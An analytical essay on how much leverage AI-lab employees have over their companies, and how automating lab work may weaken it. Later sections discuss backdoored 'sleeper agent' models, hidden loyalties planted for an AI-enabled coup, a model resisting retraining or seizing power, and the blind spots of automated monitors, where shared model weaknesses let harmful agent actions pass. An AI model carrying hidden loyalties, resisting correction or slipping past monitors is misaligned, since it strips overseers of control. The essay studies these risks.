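In a 2000 article on class compromise, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers get from their position in the economy, from associational power, which they get from organising, for example in a union. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divided structural power into marketplace power, which workers have if employers compete for their skills, and workplace power, which they have if a stoppage where they work would halt production elsewhere.

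People at AI labs can be hard to replace without having offers from competitors, and vice versa. A famous researcher may get offers from every competitor even though colleagues could continue the research. The five engineers in the earlier example, who alone can repair the software that connects a lab's chips, could stop an expensive training run even if no competitor had heard of them. But unless they agree on a demand, their position gives them no say in whether the lab accepts a military contract. Staff can organise without a union, and a shared document that people can sign may be enough.

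The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is very easy, those who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its most persistent critics. OpenAI lost such a critic when Jan Leike moved to Anthropic.

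As a rough rule, a company has a financial reason to give in to a threat by staff to leave if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that staff carry out the threat, *L* is the company's loss if they do, and *C* is the cost of giving in. If executives see a 5% chance of a walkout that would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million, which would justify dropping a $9 million contract but not a $500 million one. The rule leaves out reputation, principle and the worry that one concession will invite more demands, but it suggests that staff will win small concessions more often than large ones.

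### The argument for relying on staff

A Brookings commentary describes the talent at AI labs as "both society's first line of defense and its last". That can be true only if these workers are hard to replace, can act together, and enough of them will accept the consequences of a fight with their employer. They must also want what is good for the public, because otherwise their leverage could do harm.

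The commentary, written by a venture capitalist, reports that lab executives agree in private and that lab employees confirmed its main argument. Neither is strong evidence, because employees may enjoy hearing that they are powerful, and venture capitalists can profit when talented people leave to found start-ups, departures the commentary presents as good.

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power from high demand for scarce talent. He considered the prospects for further activism uncertain.

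Labs still compete fiercely for some people, but scarcity protects those people better as a group than as individuals. Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a risky model, and that people who resign in frustration are replaced, often by others with similar ideas. OpenAI's continued success after several departures supports this. Staff have the most leverage when the people who object are the ones the lab can't run without. For example, five communication engineers could stop a training run by refusing to work, but five policy researchers could not.

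Acting together has become harder for employees as the labs have grown. In 2023, about 740 people made up 95% of OpenAI's staff. Based on the LinkedIn count of July 2026, 95% would be almost 10,000 people, many of whom work in sales or administration and most of whom don't know one another.

Willingness to accept losses is the hardest condition to judge from a letter, since signing one usually involves little sacrifice. Scarce researchers can find another job, but they may have to give up shares that they would have received by staying. Employees can also have a lot of money tied to the share price. One with 10,000 Anthropic shares would have held $830,000 of stock at the offering price of $83, and a 10% fall from that price would have cost them $83,000. Brookings suggests that employees have less reason than executives to maximise the share price above all else, which may be true on average.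 Once people have sold their shares, however, the money makes it easier to resign.

### Protests over military work

The clearest case of staff changing a company's decision is Project Maven, in which Google helped the US Department of Defense use machine learning to analyse drone video. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed the letter, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

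The signers got less than they asked for. Google completed the existing contract and remained open to other military work, while the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google also gave up little money at first. It had told employees the contract was worth $9 million, although internal e-mails published by The Intercept showed hopes of up to $250 million a year. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

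Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with Israel's government that Google shared with Amazon. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. In May around 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. Signers told Time magazine in August that they had received no meaningful response.

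The larger sums at stake may explain part of the difference, as the rough rule predicts. Google had also cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and employees who fear being laid off have less marketplace power.

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Within a day or so of the Pentagon's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work, which it said preserved limits on surveillance and weapons. A few days later it tightened the wording on surveillance. OpenAI's employees did not prevent the agreement, and it is hard to say how much of the change in wording they caused, because many customers had objected too.

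Google was negotiating a similar agreement. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), hundreds of the company's AI researchers signed a letter in April asking Pichai to keep its AI out of classified military work. They wrote that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". The next day The Information reported that Google had signed the agreement. The protest had a similar aim to the one over Maven eight years earlier, but far fewer people took part, and it did not stop or visibly delay the contract.

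Some DeepMind employees have turned to unions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 people in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over military contracts. In May 2026 staff there voted to seek recognition of that union and Unite. Recognition would give them a permanent organisation, but not necessarily a say in whom Google sells to. If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the legal procedure can require it to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays. A lawful strike must also concern matters such as working conditions, so a strike over a customer would be legally risky.

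### The return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a largely new board, though one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed.

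Almost every condition favoured the staff. The board could not have replaced nearly all of the company's employees, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together and lose little by it. In the rough rule, *L* was almost everything OpenAI had, and *p* was unusually high.

Employees' motives for signing the letter are harder to judge. Before the dismissal, they had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many surely also trusted Altman, disliked how the board had acted or did not want to be among the few who refused to sign. All of these motives gave employees a reason to sign, so the letter does not show how they would act if protecting the public meant lowering the value of their shares.

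The episode also shows that staff do not always act as a check on executives. OpenAI's board had a legal duty to the company's charitable mission, and it existed partly to restrain the chief executive. The most successful use of staff leverage at an AI lab restored him and removed most of that board, though the staff may have been right that the board had made a bad decision and explained it poorly.

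### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The day after publication, thezvi put the number of signers at 1,224. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Slightly earlier, Andrew Trask had counted 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of its LinkedIn headcount), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). The shares among researchers were probably higher, since these headcounts cover all staff. Many Meta employees also signed, but thezvi noticed that staff from SpaceX's xAI were conspicuously missing.

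Signers with great authority in their companies included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders. According to thezvi, far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. This suggests that some of the people the labs would find hardest to replace are concerned about the pace of AI, though nobody threatened to stop work.

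The modest request probably helped attract signatures. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while opposing a halt. Both could support preparing the tools even if they disagreed about when to use them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi thought a stronger text would have lost signers, which seems likely. The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for having the option to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of how many employees would back a slowdown itself.

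OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Three months later, Anthropic filed for a share sale. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company said that it would not slow frontier development alone and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Its position is consistent with the letter, whose signers asked for coordination because no company wanted to slow down alone. But the letter did not get Anthropic to commit to slowing down.

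### Changing a decision or backing one

These campaigns are easier to compare if one asks what the company's leaders wanted beforehand.

| Campaign | Share of staff | What leaders wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% of Google | To keep the contract | Google let it expire |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | About 95% of OpenAI | The board wanted him gone; he wanted to return | He returned |
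| Classified work, 2026 | Under 1% of Google | To sign an agreement | Google reportedly signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1.9 to 9.8% at three labs | Broadly the same as the signers | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Only the Maven protest clearly made executives give up something they wanted. OpenAI's staff also forced a reversal in 2023, but with help from the dismissed chief executive and the company's largest investor. Anthropic's staff had little resistance to overcome in July 2026, as the company said its own research, published the month before, had already pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development.

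Employees who back their leaders' position can still make it more credible to governments and more embarrassing for executives to abandon. Signers could later remind Amodei of what he signed. But when a company welcomes a staff letter, the number of signatures is poor evidence that the same people could force the company to do something its leaders opposed.

### What Anthropic's employees can vote on

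Since going public in November 2026, Anthropic has given employees other than its co-founders Class E shares, which carry a formal vote but pay no dividends. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic says that these shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters". Outside descriptions are hardly more specific. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) calls the matters "a few narrow matters", and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) refers to "specified protections".

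Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees vote with them. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are supposed to help the company balance profit against its public purpose.

The trust is important because of its power over the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, where the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote and all the ordinary Class A shares together carry 49.9%, leaving none for Class E shares. The founders can therefore choose those three directors, but the trust's four can outvote them.

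Suppose the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for safety reasons and the founders objected. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could try to overrule the trust but would need the employees' support. Employees could protect the trust by refusing, or help the founders weaken it, perhaps because a delay would lower the value of their ordinary shares. If employees opposed a military contract that both the founders and the trust's directors wanted, nothing in these descriptions suggests that Class E shares would let them block it. They would have to rely on letters and threats to leave.

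Before the share sale, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). If employees now share the power to overrule it, outside investors have lost some power to them. Whether this makes the trust safer depends on how employees would vote when its decisions cost them money.

Employees also own Class A shares, which normally cannot change the outcome of a general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two exceptions. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a candidate, for instance, the founders' votes would split the same way and the candidate would win. The founders' share also lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders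 for 90 days. In both situations, employees' Class A shares could affect the outcome, but so could those of outside investors.

None of these votes lets employees decide when to release a model. According to Popular AI, even the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and influences them mainly by choosing directors. Brookings had imagined staff electing a representative to the board or advising executives through a works council, an elected body that some countries require companies to consult. A works council would let employees comment regularly on ordinary decisions, which the Class E vote does not appear to do.

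### Why should employees decide?

The employees of AI labs are not elected, and even tens of thousands of well-paid people, many of them in one part of California, do not represent everyone their products affect. When they try to keep AI out of a defence programme, they may be obstructing an elected government's policy.

Defenders can reply that nobody elected the executives either, and that refusing to do a job is different from ruling over others. This is convincing when the government can find another supplier, but less so when staff leverage is strongest, because a refusal by the only people able to do the work amounts to a veto. Some employees accept that their leverage should be limited. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. The letter follows that principle by asking the government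 to prepare the tools.

A refusal may also do no more than change the supplier. After Google left Maven, other contractors did the work, and OpenAI agreed to classified work while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon. If the replacement is less careful than the company that refused, the protest could make matters worse. But a refusal can delay a project, raise its cost or draw attention to it. The "We Will Not Be Divided" signers tried to stop customers from simply switching suppliers by organising at competing companies.

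But coordination between competitors can break antitrust law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise many antitrust issues. US law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition, and an agreement to delay better models could harm customers even if the purpose were safety.

Asking the government to act is much safer legally. US courts generally protect joint petitions to the government, even when competitors make them, so the July letter itself should be protected. Labour law also protects employees who organise over their own working conditions. It is less clear whether that protection would cover staff at several labs who jointly refused to build a dangerous model, particularly if executives took part.

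In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from joining their staff in the next campaign.

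The companies' leaders have disagreed about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would be more useful to staff if it also covered employees who organise across companies.

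### Whistleblowers and public resignations

Whistleblowing does not require leverage. An employee whom the company could easily replace may still have evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator can act on a report whoever made it. However, employees are less likely to report wrongdoing if they feel unsafe doing so.

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to allow criticism, set up anonymous reporting and stop retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

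California partly filled that gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must involve an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report at least monthly.

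These special protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster might not qualify, even if they noticed that a test result had disappeared. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct. The law also does not clearly protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

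In the European Union, existing whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

People who want to warn the public, rather than a regulator, often resign first. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). In Hirschman's terms, the researcher combined exit (leaving) with voice (speaking out). A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The researcher's warning reached people far outside the industry, including the singer Sheryl Crow, who joined the discussion.

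Anthropic filed publicly for its share sale about six weeks later and began trading in November. One departure from a company of more than 5,000 people was never likely to stop the sale. The colleague who stayed may have more influence over later decisions, if Anthropic keeps tolerating such remarks. It has a practical reason to do so, since a lab's employees might leave if it stopped them from frightening the public. Semafor made this point as a joke in a mock list of risks for investors.

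## How the dependence changes when AI does the upkeep

Employees have leverage only while their company needs their work, and AI now does a good deal of that work. If AI's share keeps growing, a lab may worry less about who resigns. It may also end up with systems that nobody on its staff understands and executives who no longer need anyone's cooperation.

### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, according to Nolan. It warned that a model misbehaving internally could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. It also expects that it may become less able to measure such problems, because models have become better at hiding their objectives.

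Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, according to OpenAI figures reported in 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Agents therefore supplied about three-quarters of the research division's working hours, though an agent can spend hours on an idea that a researcher would drop in minutes. The median researcher used about $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, so skill in managing agents may be concentrated.

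OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

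In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, so an engineer who leaves a check to an agent will get a bad result about one time in five. They succeeded at only 25% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models, which is the kind of difficult programming that a lab's few specialists do.

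The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase.

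These numbers imply that Anthropic's pace would fall by roughly 40% without its models. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase, so taking the models away would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2. Taking the researchers away would presumably do far more harm, if people at Anthropic still choose what the models work on, as they do at OpenAI.

METR's estimate is shaky. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it comes mostly from tests with clear answers and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore cannot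 tell whether a shortage of experts is a bottleneck.

Models do best where a computer can check the answer. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete, and in its original results this time doubled every four months. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Checking each new model properly requires new tests, so labs still need people for this part of upkeep.

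In a pilot experiment for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR also measured how much expert time a better model saves. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A team that lost access to Fable 5 and went back to Opus 4.6 would therefore need almost twice as many hours for the same result.

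Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. By Naam's calculation, benchmark trends implied that the best models in September could handle 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's comparison with internal company data implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap may arise because employees sometimes set impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses.

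METR and Naam could both be right. A researcher can start ten agents, discard nine failures and keep one good result, which speeds up research even if most attempts fail. Failures are more harmful in upkeep, because a bad repair to a live system can do damage before anyone notices. A lab can therefore gain a great deal from AI and still depend on the people who can tell a good repair from a bad one.

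### Two predictions about know-how

An optimist would expect the departure of experts to matter less, because AI preserves and spreads what they know. If the five engineers who maintain a lab's chip-communication software work with an agent, the agent can record each fault they trace, including the abandoned guesses that nobody would put in a manual. A colleague who meets a similar fault at night can ask the model. If training builds some of this skill into the model's weights, the lab can copy it as often as it likes and keep it after the engineers leave.

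Evidence from customer support suggests that AI can spread know-how in this way. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant had learned from past conversations which answers worked. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced or less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, while the best gained little. Agents kept some of the improvement during outages, so they had evidently learned from the assistant.

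But customers' problems are often similar, whereas the most expensive training faults may be new. Records also contain only what someone noticed. Nobody at the original Fogbank plant knew that an impurity made the process work, so training a model on the plant's records would probably not have revealed it.

In a pessimistic scenario, people stop understanding systems they did not write. Engineers approve changes that look right, and after a few years nobody can explain the design. The dependence then shifts to the model, the company that supplies it and the few people who can still intervene when it fails.

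A supplier can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to how well its model works. Nolan recounts that in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump announced that he had ordered every part of the federal government to give up its products. An agency could follow such an order much more easily if its staff could still do the work themselves.

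Both predictions could come true in the same lab. Suppose any of 100 engineers can repair the communication software with a model's help, but only three can do it alone. The bus factor is normally 100 but falls to 3 when the model is unavailable or has caused the fault. A lab that tests its staff only with the model running would not detect this drop.

### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

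*Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, describes how automation can erode skill. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to human operators, who mostly watch and take over only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. By then they are out of practice, and they know less about the current state of the plant because they have not been controlling it. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automatic system rely on skills they learned by running the plant by hand, but their successors never get that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

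The same could happen in a lab. Suppose 40 engineers repair 400 serious training faults a year, or ten each. If agents then take over 98% of the repairs and the lab keeps four engineers, those four repair the eight faults the agents could not fix, or two each. Newcomers have even less experience to draw on. More than four in five Anthropic employees joined after 2024, so many of them have probably never maintained its systems without AI.

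Bainbridge did not test the argument experimentally. Some of the best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

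Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but causes other than lost skill could. The patients were different, and the doctors may have been more tired or hurried, because the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it three months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but it also fits with a change in something besides skill.

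Experiments on programmers can separate the causes better, because researchers randomly assign who gets AI. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

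Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write or fix everything scored under 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or questioned it about code it had written typically scored 65% or more. But people chose their own approach, so the more careful learners may have done better anyway. The study also covered only one library and did not test anyone weeks later. Still, the finding is a little more believable because Anthropic sells AI for programming and had no commercial reason to want this result.

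Other experiments are more reassuring. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2025), Matthias Lehmann, Philipp Cornelius and Fabian Sting ran two laboratory experiments with people learning to program and found no overall effect of AI on learning. Further analysis suggested that people learned less about a topic when AI solved the exercises for them and more when it explained the material.

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues tested whether developers can maintain code that someone else wrote with AI help. They recruited 151 people, almost all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others later extended that code without AI. The second group was not significantly slower on the AI-assisted code than on code written without AI. However, the application was small, and a person had supervised every change, which is less common when agents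 work for hours.

These experiments support a limited version of the pessimistic prediction. People who hand a task to AI may learn less about it, but AI-assisted code need not be harder to understand, and people can use AI in ways that teach them. None of the experiments followed engineers for years. A lab could protect its staff's skills by having them repair recorded faults without AI, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. This would be harder for faults that appear only in very large models, such as the jumps in PaLM's error rate.

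### When leaders no longer need cooperation

Engineers who keep their skills may still lose their leverage if AI can do their jobs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try. Their argument has five premises:

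1. Even dictators need many people to cooperate, including soldiers, civil servants and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what leaders can do.
3. AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of them.
4. Leaders could make this AI loyal to themselves, either openly or through hidden loyalties that are hard to detect.
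5. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

If all five hold, leaders lose a check that came from needing other people, who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. OpenAI's board gave in to its staff in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. The board would have had much less reason to give in if it could have run the company with AI.

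The premise that AI can replace people does not yet hold for a whole lab, let alone an army. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities, and its agents fail most of the hardest programming tasks. But METR's results suggest that this could change within a few years.

Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which shows that a developer can plant a behaviour that survives later training, though a loyalty to one person would be more complicated. Exclusive access already exists, since labs use more capable models internally than those they sell, as a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz noted.

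The models might refuse to help someone gain power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse such requests even if they come from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier or employee refusing an order. But whoever controls training can train a model not to refuse, and labs already make such versions to test what a model could do if misused. A model that resisted retraining would be a stronger check on executives, but its mistakes would also be harder for anyone to correct.

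Plotters would also have to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that plotters could not easily use other people to control the AI during a coup. A model with its own aims might then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious executive, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous.

Outside institutions can still constrain a lab that no longer needs its staff. The lab still needs electricity, chips, customers and permission to operate, and a government can send police to a data centre. Even a leading AI company is exposed to such pressure. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Nolan. These institutions constrain a company's executives more than they constrain a head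 of state, who may control some of them.

An important check on leaders could therefore weaken, but it doesn't follow that they would take advantage of this or succeed if they tried. The weaker check would also matter well before any coup, because executives who need fewer people can more easily ignore objections to a risky release or a military contract.

### A lab cut from 5,000 people to 50

Suppose a lab reduces its staff from 5,000 to 50 and leaves the rest of the work to its own models. Ten of the 50 can repair the training system with AI, but only two can repair it without AI. Most repairs are quicker than before. Then an update gives the current model a fault that also makes it misdiagnose other faults. The lab can switch to an older model if it has kept one running, or pay for a competitor's. Otherwise it depends on the two people who can make repairs without AI, and they may not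 have worked that way for years.

The same ten people could have more leverage than any ten employees had before, since a walkout might eventually stop the company. This is a serious objection to the idea that automation ends reliance on staff, but it applies only while the models cannot replace these people. Their leverage also does not help if executives choose who stays.

Suppose 5% of the original staff would refuse to help executives give a model a secret loyalty. If the lab picked its 50 remaining employees at random, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would refuse. If executives favoured people they trusted, so that each of the 50 had only a 1% chance of refusing, that chance would fall to about 40%. A refusal would block the order only if no colleague or model could do the work instead.

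Employees cannot refuse to help with a secret change to the training data if they do not know about it. At the larger lab, though, the people who prepare the data, watch the run, test the model and read users' complaints could each discover the change by accident. At the smaller lab, agents do most of this work, and one executive with the right access could instruct them directly.

Agents might notice more than people did, since they can compare every change with the approved version without getting bored. But if the same executive can alter the logs or retrain the model that reads them, the other 49 may have no way to find out. To have a realistic chance of finding out, some of them would need their own access to the original records and a separate model that the executive could not change.

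## How much automated oversight a small staff can check

Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that people can examine well enough to catch and correct problems. The imaginary lab of 50 people would have very little, but even a lab of thousands could not check everything its agents do. Labs therefore use automated oversight, in which AI systems do most of the checking and people review only the cases those systems flag.

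Automated oversight usually has four steps. An AI system acts, perhaps by running a command or changing a file. An automated monitor, often another language model, checks the action and flags it if it looks harmful. A person reviews the flag. If something is wrong, someone with authority blocks the action, withdraws the system's access or shuts it down.

Some monitors block an action until a person or another program clears it, while others check the records afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both kinds among the company's safeguards. Blocking is safer, because the harm may already be done by the time the records are checked, but it interrupts someone's work with every false alarm.

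A simple formula gives the number of harmful actions that the chain stops:

stopped = H × m × v × r × s

The number of harmful actions stopped is H × m × v × r × s, where H is the number of harmful actions, m is the share that the monitor flags, v is the share of flags that people have time to read, r is the share of harmful flags they recognise as harmful, and s is the share of those that someone stops in time. Because the shares multiply, the fraction of harmful actions stopped cannot exceed the smallest share. If people can read only a tenth of the flags, they cannot stop more than a tenth of the harmful actions, however good the monitor is.

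### A worked example

Suppose a lab's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 95 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000. Reviewers then receive about 10,100 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of the flagged actions are harmful. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 105 reviewers a full eight-hour day.

Ten reviewers could read 960 flags. If they chose the flags at random, they would see about nine of the harmful actions. A monitor that caught every harmful action but raised as many false alarms would increase that number only to 9.5. Halving the false alarms instead would increase it to about 18.

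A second automated filter can reduce the load much further. Suppose it checks every flag more thoroughly and passes on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 190 flags, which two people could read in a day.

| Arrangement | Flags sent to people | Reviewers | Harmful actions they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, full staff | 10,100 | 105 | 95 |
| One filter, small staff | 10,100 | 10 | 9 |
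| Two filters | 190 | 2 | 90 |

Anthropic measured the error rates of a pair of filters like this in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Claude Code is its programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves the agent's actions. On its own, the quick first filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. When a second, slower filter reconsidered the actions the first had stopped, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. There were only 52 real cases, so the miss rates are rough. Still, they show that a second filter added to reduce the workload can dismiss real alarms as well as false ones.

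The second filter in the example is not run on the five harmful actions that the first one missed. The lab could run it on the unflagged actions too, but this would help only if the two filters had different weaknesses. If both use the same underlying model, they may miss the same kinds of harmful actions, and an agent's convincing explanation of a harmful action may lead both to pass it. Reviewers would then have a short queue and no sign that harmful actions were missing from it.

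### How carefully people review

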